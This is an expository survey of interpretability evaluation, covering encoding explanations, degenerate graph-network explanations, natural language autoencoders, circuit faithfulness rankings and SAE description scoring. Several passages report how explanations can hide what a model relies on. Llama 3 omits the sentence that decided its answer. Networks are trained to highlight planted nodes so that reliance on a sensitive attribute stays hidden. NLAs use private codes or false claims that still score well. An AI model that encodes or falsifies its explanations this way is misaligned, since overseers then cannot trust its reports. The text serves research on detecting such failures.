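Encoding can be much less obvious than in the example of height and hair colour. For a patient with chest pain, a troponin blood test indicates whether the heart is injured. If it is, a heart scan best predicts the patient's risk of dying. If not, a chest X-ray does. An explanation that shows only the X-ray includes a relevant input but leaves out the blood test that made it relevant.

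### How STRIPE-X ranks encoding explanations

A toy problem with three coin flips, a, b and c, has the same structure as the troponin example. The label copies a 90% of the time when c is 1, and copies b 90% of the time when c is 0. An encoding explanation shows whichever of a and b the label usually copies for that value of c, but hides c itself.

A test called ROAR removes the selected inputs and checks whether a newly trained model can still predict the label from the rest. Here the new model can't, because only c and the irrelevant coin remain, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that the same happens with a related test, FRESH.

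EVAL-X does better. In the version they study, the score is the average logarithm of the probability that the selected values alone give to the true label. Puli and colleagues prove that only an honest explanation can reach the maximum. This is compatible with the earlier exploit, which only needed to come close to the maximum. But EVAL-X can still prefer an encoding explanation to an honest one that falls short of the maximum. Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty:

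STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

φ is the average mutual information between the method's choice and the label once the selected values are known. It measures how much the choice gives away, and it is zero exactly when the explanation isn't encoding. Puli and colleagues set α to 20. For the coin flips, the formulas give these scores:

| Inputs shown | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 | −0.33 |
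| Always a | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Only whichever of a and b matters | Yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |

When an explanation can show only one input, EVAL-X ranks the encoding explanation first and STRIPE-X ranks it last. An explanation of this problem without encoding cannot score below −0.69, the score a reader gets by giving each label a 50% chance, so any lower STRIPE-X score is a sign of encoding.

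Puli and colleagues also found encoding that nobody had deliberately introduced. They gave the language model Llama 3 reviews that used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some ended with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They told the model to select every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it selected the right adjective but left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective was right. Its explanations scored −2.78.

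STRIPE-X takes more work than EVAL-X because researchers have to train a model to estimate which inputs the method will select. Any error in that estimate is multiplied by 20, so an explanation that encodes nothing can fail. A smaller α would reduce this risk but let more explanations that do encode pass. The proof shows only that a large enough α exists for any pair of explanations, and subtler encoding requires a larger α. The definition also applies only to explanations that select parts of the input, not to free-text explanations.

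### Self-explaining networks that explain nothing

Self-explaining graph networks produce an explanation as part of making a prediction. A graph is a set of nodes joined by connections, such as the atoms joined by bonds in a molecule. An extractor e picks out a small part R of the graph G, and a classifier g predicts the label from R alone, so R looks certain to be the reason for the prediction.

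*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network can always be right while its explanations have nothing to do with the task. In the paper's example, each graph has some red and blue nodes, plus one green node and one violet node, and the task is to say whether there are more blue nodes than red ones. The extractor compares the number of red and blue nodes, then passes on the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node if there aren't. The classifier outputs "yes" for violet and "no" for green. The explanation is therefore always the green or violet node, even though every graph contains both.

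Researchers proved that five published designs can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations like these. They then planted such explanations by rewarding networks for highlighting chosen nodes, such as background pixels in pictures of digits or punctuation in film reviews. Across three designs and four datasets, this never lowered accuracy by more than about two percentage points, and sometimes raised it. In 11 of the 12 cases, the highlighted nodes matched the planted ones almost perfectly. A company that controls the training could use this method to hide a network's reliance on a sensitive attribute.

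Azzolin and colleagues also found degenerate explanations they hadn't planted when they trained the same designs normally, but with settings that encouraged short explanations. One network classified 87% of the digits correctly while highlighting background pixels. Another classified 82.5% of the film reviews correctly while highlighting punctuation and common words such as "the". Not every network did this, and one highlighted the digits themselves. The results are still a reason to be cautious about penalising length, because a one-node code is about as short as an explanation can be.

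The planted explanations also provide a test for metrics, since a good metric should reject all of them. One existing metric replaces everything outside the explanation with material from another graph and checks whether the prediction changes. It rejected 99% of the planted explanations for digits and molecules, but at most 3% for the coloured nodes and 14% for film reviews. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test:

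EST(R, G) = max d(g(e(G)), g(e(G′))), over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

The test keeps the explanation, puts back different parts of the original graph, and records the largest change in the prediction. If the violet node were the reason for a "yes", the prediction would stay the same whichever red and blue nodes were present. With 50 variations per graph, EST rejected 94% to 100% of the planted explanations for digits and molecules, and 48% to 62% for the other two datasets.

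Trying more variations helps EST catch more bad explanations but takes more computation. EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because some of the partial graphs are unlike anything in the network's training data. It always accepts the whole graph as an explanation, so when one network highlighted every node in every film review, EST rejected none of its explanations.

### Natural language autoencoders

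Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used a similar pair of models for their natural language autoencoders (NLAs), with a few paragraphs of text as the message. The verbaliser, which writes the text z, is a copy of the model under study, and its prompt contains the activation h in place of one token. The reconstructor, which turns z back into an estimated activation AR(z), is another copy, cut off at the layer that produced h. The verbaliser's basic reward is

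r(h, z) = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For each activation, the verbaliser writes several texts, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write texts like those that received the highest rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the activation more accurately from the verbaliser's texts.

This reward doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs explained variance rose while the text became gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a passage. This brings explained variance to 0.3 or 0.4 before reinforcement learning starts. They also penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point.

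To check for hidden codes, the researchers rewrote the finished explanations without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so it depended little on exact wording or order. It fell much more when they summarised the text in two or three sentences or removed contradictions. They attribute both drops to lost information, which is reasonable for the summaries. The drop from removing contradictions is more worrying, because contradictory claims can't all be true, yet removing them made the activation harder to reconstruct.

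They also used a model to check the NLA's claims about the target model's input passage. Many were false, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For example, an explanation for a passage on Korean royal history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than details, or when they recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

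However, one experiment gives good evidence that an NLA's explanation had picked up something the model was using. At the end of one line of a couplet, the explanation suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the text to refer to a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. Claude then stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", although the edit worked only about half the time.

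### High scores for implausible text

Paraphrasing and translation can reveal a code that depends on wording, but not one that depends on meaning. Suppose a verbaliser swaps "cat" and "dog" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstructions are as good as before, and the swap survives translation into French, but a human reader gets every claim about cats or dogs wrong. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) uses this argument to prove that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

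Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. A false claim about a particular Korean king may still indicate to the reconstructor that the passage is about Korean history.

Later robustness tests, posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, show how weakly the score can depend on whether the explanations are true. The experimenters trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied the starting summaries. In one run, they asked Claude to make every statement in its summaries false. Another Claude model then judged whether the finished NLA's claims were plausible, given the passage.

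| Starting summaries | Explained variance | Plausible claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.7% |

A drop of 0.02 in the score came with a tenfold drop in plausible claims. Even for the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, while its score rose. Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Opus 4.6 had a lower explained variance, 0.61, but its claims were plausible far more often: 64% of those about themes and 24% of those about details. Choosing between these NLAs by score would therefore have favoured the worse one, though they describe different models.

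Reinforcement learning removes some kinds of nonsense. When the experimenters ended every starting summary with the same call for the destruction of Carthage, the NLA dropped the sentence within 100 training steps. Because the sentence never varied, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the passage can help the reconstructor, which may be why they remain.

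In another run, one of the experimenters first trained the NLA to repeat the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of writing a description. The reconstructor scored 0.81 when it received the exact tokens, but the verbaliser was bad at recovering them, and the pair scored only 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA at the same stage. After reinforcement learning, both NLAs scored about 0.67, but by then the "quotations" were mostly invented. For a passage in which one web company warned a television network about another, the NLA wrote what looked like an advertisement for help with finding a web developer, although its last word, "a", was correct. This was a quick experiment on one small model, but it shows that a completely different style of text can get the same score.

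Much of the score may come from the final token. The blog post *Some observations about NLA explanations* notes that explanations of a Gemma model usually have three paragraphs, and the last describes the current token. Removing the first two paragraphs harmed the reconstruction only a little, but removing the last harmed it a lot. In the Alignment Forum tests, an NLA that started from last paragraphs alone still reached 0.67. Anyone who can see the transcript already knows the final token, so this part of the score reflects information they don't need an NLA to find.

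Denamganaï measured what readers can learn from an NLA's explanations. For about 95 real conversations with each of two models, a language model wrote one true account of each conversation and several fluent false ones that changed one or two details. A judge then ranked the accounts using either the NLA's explanation or the transcript. A score of 0% means the ranking was no better than one made with shuffled evidence, and 100% means it was perfect. The judge scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen and about 25% with those for Gemma, but 92% to 100% with the transcripts. The explanations were much better for recognising which conversation an activation came from, with scores for Qwen reaching 58% to 74%.

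The transcript is an unfair baseline here because all of these questions can be answered from it. Denamganaï therefore also asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which can't be settled from the transcript alone. A simple probe could detect this in the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. This is consistent with CHIVE, where NLA descriptions didn't help predict the effects of edits.

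### Passing the test without the activations

The verbaliser is a language model with a lot of general knowledge, so it may be able to answer questions about an activation without reading much from it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two methods older than NLAs. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt without any training. Researchers commonly test both methods on simple facts, for example by taking activations from a text about the United States and asking for the country's currency.

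Li and colleagues gave the same questions to an ordinary copy of the model that saw only the text. Average accuracy over six kinds of fact was as follows:

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

A good score on this test is therefore not evidence that a method reveals anything beyond the input. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. This did about as well as LIT on most of the six tasks, so LIT could be succeeding just by recovering the text.

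For a harder test, the researchers taught a target model facts about invented people, such as each person's favourite food. The verbaliser had never seen these facts, so it could only get them from the activations. Both methods scored 0% on all six attributes. When the researchers taught the verbaliser other facts about the same world, LIT's accuracy rose to between 15% and 33%, depending on the attribute. This rise isn't good evidence that LIT read the activations, because it also scored between 12% and 45% when only the verbaliser knew the facts. A faithful method should have scored zero in that case, because the target's activations couldn't contain facts the target had never learned.

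Li and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not test NLAs, which have since had some success on a similar problem. *Taboo* models are trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs built for the models before this training to 12 taboo models, and the explanations named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used an NLA to describe the difference between a taboo model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word for most of the models.

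The NLAs can't have copied "moon" from the text, since the models never output the word. But the text contains hints, and a good guesser might work out the word from those alone. A text-only baseline like the one Li and colleagues used would show how much the activations added.

### Making activation descriptions harder to game

Starting from ordinary summaries is the easiest defence, and it keeps the text readable. But Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking then shape everything the verbaliser later writes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. They also found in informal experiments that a less aggressive form of the reward gave clearly better writing for the same explained variance, but slowed training.

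Private codes are easier to detect with a second reconstructor that was never trained with the verbaliser and so hasn't learned its code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares scores from the original reconstructor and an independent one for this reason. When Denamganaï tried a similar swap, the outside reconstructor did no worse than the original on Qwen's explanations, but the original did better on Gemma's, which suggests a partly private code. This defence requires training another large model. It also can't detect false claims that would help any reconstructor, and both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

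A more direct approach is to reward truth. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* adds a fact-checking term to the reward for an NLA on one Qwen model. The post reports that the NLA's explanations became more truthful without losing the information the reconstructor needs. However, the check only matches exact strings. An NLA could satisfy it by naming only things that appear in the passage, which would make its explanations more accurate but less useful for finding thoughts the model has not put into words.

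*Train the Model, Not the Reader* instead trains the model under study so that information is easier to decode from its activations. Researchers can then check individual claims with a simple probe. The paper measures how much this training reduces the model's ability to predict text, and calls the reduction a "tax". Even if the tax is small, the method can't be used to audit a finished model that nobody is willing to retrain.

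Ranking true accounts against similar false ones, as Denamganaï did, would be harder to game than reconstruction, because an explanation would have to rule out specific errors. But it requires knowing which account is true. That is easy for the contents of a conversation but much harder for what a model was privately considering, and finding that out is the main reason to want an NLA.

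## Whether inflated scores still rank explanations correctly

Many of the scores discussed so far are too high, but researchers mostly use scores to compare explanations. If a metric adds 0.2 to every explanation's score, their ranking stays the same, and someone choosing between two circuits or two SAE designs needs only the ranking.

Inflated scores still rank explanations correctly if the inflation is about the same for everything in the comparison. Suppose explanation A should score 0.6 and B should score 0.5. If the metric inflates both by 0.2, they score 0.8 and 0.7. If it inflates A by 0.1 and B by 0.3, they score 0.7 and 0.8, so B ranks higher despite being worse. The ranking is safe only when differences in inflation, plus any random error, are smaller than the difference in quality. This condition is easy to meet when one explanation is good and the other is terrible, but much harder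 when both are decent, as they usually are when researchers are trying to improve a method. Searching for high scores makes it harder still, because the search tends to pick the candidates with the most inflation.

### Pairs of circuits of the same size

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the defence on pairs of circuits with exactly the same number of components. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as

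F = −average of D_KL(p_M ‖ p_C)

Here p_M and p_C are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to each possible next token. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and is 0 if they are identical. On 100 other prompts they measured Q, the share of the circuit's answers that match the full model's, mistakes included. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

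Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Researchers ran four automated search methods 30 times each on four tasks in small language models, then compared pairs of circuits that the same method found for the same task. With resample ablation, faithfulness scores misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Random guessing would misrank about half, so the scores were informative but often wrong.

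In most of these mistakes, the circuit with the higher faithfulness had only a slightly lower Q. The table shows the differences, pooled across the four methods.

| Ablation used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked | Median loss in Q | Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 18.0% | 0.67 points | 0.7% |
| Mean | 27.6% | 1.00 points | 2.6% |
| Zero | 41.2% | 1.67 points | 9.5% |

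On three of the four tasks, Q is based on 300 answers, because the researchers ran each of the 100 prompts with three sets of replacement activations. A loss of 0.67 points is therefore about two answers in 300. Geng and colleagues did not require a minimum gap to count a misranking, so some of the 18% probably reflects luck in which prompts ended up in which set.

Some of it also reflects a disagreement about what counts as a better circuit. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 60% and "John" 40%. One circuit gives "Mary" 95%, so its answer matches the model's, but its divergence from the model is 0.56. Another gives "Mary" 49%, so its answer doesn't match, but its divergence is only 0.02. The first circuit ranks higher on Q, while the second ranks higher on faithfulness. A pair that behaved like this on most prompts would count as a misranking under the definition, but a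 researcher who wanted to know how the model weighs the two names could reasonably prefer the faithfulness ranking.

### Context distortion

To check that the search methods weren't to blame, Geng and colleagues also made candidates by hand. They replaced parts of a published circuit, from one component to three quarters of them, with components outside it. These candidates differed much more in quality. On the IOI task, average Q fell from 99% with one component replaced to 48% with the most replaced. Faithfulness ranked these candidates better, as the defence would predict, misranking only 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs with resample ablation.

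With other kinds of ablation, faithfulness could misrank circuits even when their quality differed greatly. In the Greater-Than task, the model finishes a span of years such as "from 1732 to 17", and any ending above 32 is correct. Q for this task counts correct answers instead of matches with the model. For the same circuits and Q values, replacing resample ablation with zero ablation raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, slightly worse than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness was on average 26 points worse.

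Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions of it, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

They attribute these reversals to *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit still receive signals from components outside it, and ablation replaces those signals. Suppose a component passes on the right name only when its total input is above 5. In the full model, it gets 3 from inside the circuit and a constant 3 from outside. Zero ablation removes the outside signal, so the component stops passing on the name, and a circuit that relies on it appears not to work. A worse circuit whose components need less outside input can then score higher. Resample ablation would keep the constant 3, but it can cause the same problem when outside signals vary between sentences.

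Geng and colleagues tested this by undoing part of the ablation. They selected 100 misranked pairs whose Q differed by at least half a point and restored the full model's signals on some of the connections that the circuits left out. In 96 of the 100 pairs, faithfulness then favoured the circuit with the higher Q, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring around 5% of the groups of connections was enough, typically the signals going into one component.

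The figure of 96 is less impressive than it looks because the search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair. If an arbitrary change to the context had a one in ten chance of reversing a ranking, at least one of 50 independent tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. Checking the result on new prompts doesn't rule out the possibility that arbitrary changes would work too. Geng and colleagues didn't run a control that made equally large changes without restoring the model's real signals. The experiment shows that small changes in context can decide which of two circuits ranks higher, but it is weaker evidence that the model's real signals correct the order.

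### Whether the yardstick is distorted too

Geng and colleagues measured Q under resample ablation, so context distortion affects Q as well. They couldn't avoid this, since a circuit that runs with everything else intact is just the full model. The jump to 53.4% therefore shows that zero ablation and resample ablation rank the circuits differently, but not which ranking is right. If they had defined Q with zero ablation, resample ablation might have looked faulty instead. Miller and colleagues' finding that the choice of ablation partly defines the task strengthens this objection.

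Geng and colleagues defend Q by pointing out that the published IOI circuit matches 99% of the model's answers and that Q generally falls as they swap out more of a published circuit. But the published circuit for completing Python documentation matches only 34%, and three of the four search methods found circuits that did better on average. So either the published circuit is poor or Q is a bad measure of it.

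Better support comes from small models that other researchers had built to contain a known mechanism. In one of them, zero ablation misranked 129 of 180 comparisons between the built-in mechanism and an edited version, while resample ablation misranked two. In those 129, the circuit that zero ablation favoured was on average 61 points worse. There is reason apart from Q to think the built-in mechanism is the better circuit, so zero ablation did get the order wrong here. The rates of 13% to 24% for resample ablation in ordinary language models lack this independent support. Geng and colleagues also accept that a circuit can match all the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them.

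Using several scores at once doesn't solve the problem. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two more scores, the differences in logits and in probabilities. Among the circuits found by search, the worse circuit scored better on all three in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. All three scores are computed from the same ablated runs, so they share any distortion the ablation causes.

Rankings of whole models by circuit simplicity can also depend on the faithfulness threshold the researcher chooses. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in an ordinary fine-tuned model and in one trained on adversarial inputs. Over the whole range of circuit sizes, the ordinary model does better. But the adversarially trained model needs substantially fewer connections to reach 90% or 95% faithfulness, and the two tie at 85%.

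### Ranking feature descriptions

For written descriptions of features, the larger threat to rankings is noise. van der Ben and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

Between-feature variance reflects lasting differences between features. Within-feature variance is how much one feature's score varies when researchers repeat the test with an irrelevant detail changed, such as the sample of passages they use.

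| Feature | First sample | Second sample, same order | Second sample, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The average rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in both cases, but the ICC is 0.95 when the features keep their order and −1 when the order reverses. (A true share of variance can't be negative, but an estimate can be if a feature's own scores differ more than the features do.)

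The experiments covered simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. A judge rates how clearly each passage expresses the feature's description, and purity measures whether the feature is most active on the passages that express it. Each cell below gives the ICC for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
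| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Sample of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A low ICC in the top row can be justified, since a feature that responds to computer code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. But two general collections of web text also gave different rankings, which is harder to justify. The choice of passages within a single collection should make no difference, yet it had some of the worst effects.

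In one bad case, a feature in Pythia got simulation scores from −0.18 to 0.73 across five samples, even though the descriptions were nearly identical, all of them about algebraic equations. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Detection may still rank features unreliably, though, because it gave most of them similar scores, and even a little noise can reorder features that all score about 0.6.

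The simulation results may not apply fully to OpenAI's original method. OpenAI's simulator predicts the activation at every token, while van der Ben and colleagues ask for one number per passage in the prompt they print. A correlation based on so few numbers would be noisier.

Lists of the best features were just as unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured the overlap between top-ten lists as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, relative to chance. When they reworded the descriptions in Pythia, the detection lists overlapped 43 times as much as expected by chance, or about nine features in common. But with a new sample of passages, the simulation, detection and purity lists, drawn from roughly 240 features, shared less than one feature on average with the originals, so anyone who picks the ten "most interpretable" features for closer study is mostly picking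 at random.

### Comparing SAE designs

Researchers often care less about single features than about which SAE design is better. Noise matters less for that comparison because independent errors largely cancel in an average. With 250 features, the error in the average is about one sixteenth as large as the error in a single feature's score. But errors that affect all features together don't cancel. The average simulation score for Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five samples of passages, so two papers that each used one sample could report very different averages for the same SAE.

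van der Ben and colleagues also compared the variance caused by the body of text, the sample, the describing model and the wording with the variance caused by the SAE's design. Design accounted for at most 3% of this total in seven of the eight combinations of metric and model. The exception was detection on Apertus, for which the paper gives 11% in one place and 15% in another. They conclude that differences between published scores may reflect differences in procedure instead of differences between SAEs.

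The small share for design could mean that the three designs tested are about equally interpretable, rather than that the metrics can't detect differences between them. The metrics' disagreement about the order is more worrying. A Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, came last of the three on simulation in Pythia but first on detection. The same thing happened to a BatchTopK SAE in Apertus. Unless simulation and detection measure different qualities, at least one of them ranked the designs incorrectly. The gaps were also small. Average detection scores for the three designs in Pythia differed by 0.021, and changing the sample of passages moved the average by 0.018.

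If errors are random, a score's correlation with any stable quality of the features can't exceed the square root of its reliability. With a reliability (ICC) of 0.18, detection scores from a single sample could correlate at most 0.42 with the true quality of Pythia's features. An ICC of 0.93 would allow a high correlation but wouldn't show that there was one.

A reliable rule can still rank descriptions wrongly if it ignores what distinguishes them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) uses 80 artificial features, each with strong activity on one kind of text and weaker activity on another. Each feature has a correct description of which is which and a wrong one that swaps them. The paper measures how often a scoring rule ranks the correct description first, counting a tie as half. DAME, a rule that accounts for the strength of activity, beat binary detection by 42 percentage points and a version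 of fuzzing by 76. Since no rule can exceed 100%, detection scored at most 58% and fuzzing at most 24%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The test is deliberately hard on rules that only check whether a feature is active, but real descriptions can also differ mainly in their claims about strength.

### Which comparisons are safe

Inflated scores usually still rank explanations correctly when the differences between them are large. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. In detection tests by Chen, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.80 with the real descriptions and 0.50 with shuffled ones. Published claims that a circuit beats a random one, or that a description beats one borrowed from another feature, are therefore fairly safe if both were tested the same way.

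A metric with a known shortcut can still rank explanations correctly, and Chen did not find that the leak in fuzzing had changed published rankings. In another of Chen's tests, passages stitched together from four snippets gave higher simulation scores than natural passages for 43 of 49 features, by 0.146 on average. Inflation distorts a ranking less when it affects nearly every feature than when it affects only some, but the ranking is reliable only if the scores also rise by similar amounts.

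Comparing circuits within a study is reasonably safe if the circuits are the same size, the researchers used resample ablation, and the gap in behaviour is at least several percentage points. Smaller gaps should count as ties unless they hold up on new prompts. Rankings based on zero ablation need a second test with another kind of ablation. Comparing faithfulness figures from different papers is unsafe unless the papers used the same procedure. This is one reason for shared benchmarks such as the one by Mueller and colleagues.

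For feature descriptions, a ranking based on one sample of passages is nearly useless on most of these metrics. Repeating the test can help, because averaging n samples raises an ICC of r to nr / (1 + (n − 1)r) if the errors are independent. Ten samples would then raise the ICC in Pythia from 0.35 to 0.84 for fuzzing and from 0.18 to 0.68 for detection, but would not help simulation, whose ICC was about zero. van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several samples before comparing SAEs, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the top lists overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance.

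When the result matters, researchers can check a metric's ranking with people. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three annotators used descriptions from several methods to decide which of two texts with similar meanings would activate a feature. They chose correctly more often with the paper's own descriptions than with those from the other methods. A vague description wouldn't have helped them much, because it would have fit both texts about equally well. With 50 features per annotator, such a test can confirm only a large lead.

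## Whether success on models with known mechanisms carries over to real ones

People can judge whether a description fits some texts, but they can't see whether an account of a model's internals is true. To check that, researchers build models in which they deliberately plant mechanisms or behaviours, so the correct explanation is known. A good metric should score that explanation above wrong ones, and a good method should find it.

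Applying the result to an ordinary model also assumes that the planted model resembles it in whatever way affects the metric. Failure is therefore easier to interpret than success. The SAEs reconstructed artificial data well but missed most of its true features, which showed that explained variance can mislead. Even if they had found every feature, they could still have failed on a language model.

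### Training a known circuit into a transformer

Tracr converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the model's circuit is known. But most of the resulting weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on such a model may not work on a trained one. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit.

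Gupta and colleagues start with an algorithm drawn as a diagram of steps and assign each step to a part of the new model, usually an attention head or MLP block. Training then combines three losses:

- The *behaviour loss* penalises wrong answers when the model runs normally.
- The *interchange loss* compares the model with the algorithm after a swap. One step of the algorithm takes its value from a second input, the assigned part of the model takes its activation from the same input, and the two outputs should match.
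- The *strictness loss* applies the swap to a part with no assigned step. The output should not change.

Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and one part of the model is meant to compute 3x. For an input of 1, the answer is 5. If that part's activation is replaced with the one it has for an input of 5, the model should output 17.

The strictness loss was new. Without it, one part outside the planned circuit could add x and another could subtract it. The two would cancel out in normal use, and training would never swap either one, but each would affect the answer. Models trained without this loss did rely on parts outside the planned circuit. Gupta and colleagues used the loss to train their 16 main models until they passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs.

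Training on swaps still allows a part outside the circuit to contribute a constant, since swapping a constant changes nothing. This may be why zero ablation of such parts affected the output, while mean ablation did not. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A benchmark whose models were trained on swaps will favour metrics that use swaps, so it can't be used to settle which kind of ablation is right.

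The models are more realistic than Tracr's. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained transformers, and they responded more like ordinary models when the researchers ablated everything the search method ACDC had excluded.

Testing on models with known mechanisms can also reveal differences between methods that seemed equally good before. An earlier study, which graded mostly against circuits found by hand, found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components to keep. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly. But EAP's poor result may be partly due to how InterpBench's models were made, because EAP relies on gradients and these models had very small ones, possibly because of their unusually strict training.

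Each InterpBench model is tiny and does only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that this makes the benchmark a worst-case test, because a method that can't find the circuit in these models won't give faithful results on a large one. That inference is reasonable only if the method fails because of a basic flaw rather than a quirk of models with planted circuits.

### Planted and real circuits side by side

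MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, makes it possible to compare the two kinds of test. On ordinary models, Mueller and colleagues calculate their two scores for search methods as areas:

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(C_k)| dk

C_k is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the model's connections, and F is normalised faithfulness. Higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) and lower CMD (circuit–model distance) are better. In practice, F is measured at ten circuit sizes and the points are joined with straight lines.

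If a circuit's F is 0.8 with 10% of the connections, 1.2 with 50% and 1 with all of them, its CPR over that range is 0.95 and its CMD is 0.13. A perfect match would get 0.90 and 0, so the circuit scores better on CPR than a perfect match because it overshoots.

Covering many sizes prevents researchers from reporting only the most flattering one, but the formulas give small circuits little weight. If a method's circuits reproduced none of the behaviour with up to 5% of the connections and all of it from 10% upwards, its CMD would be only about 0.07, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. People have the best chance of understanding the smallest circuits, so a good CMD is weak evidence that a method finds circuits people can understand.

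Neither score requires a known mechanism. For comparison, Mueller and colleagues also trained a model with a planted IOI circuit. On this model they measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen (lower is better) |
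|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| EAP-IG, inputs version | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, activations version | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG does well on every test, but the tests can disagree sharply about the other methods. Exact edge patching, which swaps the signal on each connection in turn and measures the effect, did worse than guessing on the planted circuit but had the lowest CMD on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which look for similar signals at both ends of a connection, tied with one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but did far worse on both real models.

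This is evidence against the worst-case argument, but it isn't conclusive. Mueller and colleagues used only one planted model, and they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. CMD also measures whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour, not whether it is the true mechanism, so either column could be the misleading one.

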